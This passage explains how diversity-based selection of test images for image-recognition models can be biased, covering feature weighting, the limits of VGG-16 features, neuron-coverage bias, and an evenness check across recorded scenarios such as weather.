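A set chosen by features can also look balanced in the feature space while its images all share something important. Suppose 20 features change from 0 to 1 when a road scene moves from a city to a forest, but only one changes when a pedestrian steps into the road. The city and forest scenes are √20, or about 4.5, apart, while two otherwise identical scenes with and without a pedestrian are only 1 apart. A method that selects distant images will vary the background long before it varies the pedestrians.

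Aghababaeyan and colleagues rescale every feature to the same range, but 20 features that all respond to the background still count 20 times. Rescaling could even make the problem worse by enlarging small differences unrelated to how the model fails.

The researchers acknowledge that a poor representation of the images could undermine their results. They defend VGG-16 by pointing out that ImageNet has more than 14 million images in 22,000 categories. The standard version of VGG-16 was trained on a much smaller part of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories. They also have to adapt some images before VGG-16 can process them, for example by enlarging them and copying a single grey channel into three colour channels.

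Selecting tests by the model's own neurons instead of a separate extractor can still bias the test set. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' digit network, it favoured images that looked like an eight. They also point out that a single picture of a vehicle and a stop sign can activate the neurons for both. Maximising neuron coverage could therefore favour crowded scenes and neglect empty roads.

A tester can check for this kind of bias using information that played no part in the selection, such as the time of day, the weather or the location. The tester can measure evenness across these scenarios instead of across predicted classes. The road pool in the example has an evenness of 0.29. If a diverse set of 100 images from it had 40 daytime, 30 night, 20 foggy and 10 snowy scenes, its evenness would be 0.92, which would be evidence that daylight no longer dominates. The check covers only recorded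 scenarios. If every image in the set came from a clean camera lens, the tester could not tell from the weather records that dirty lenses were untested.
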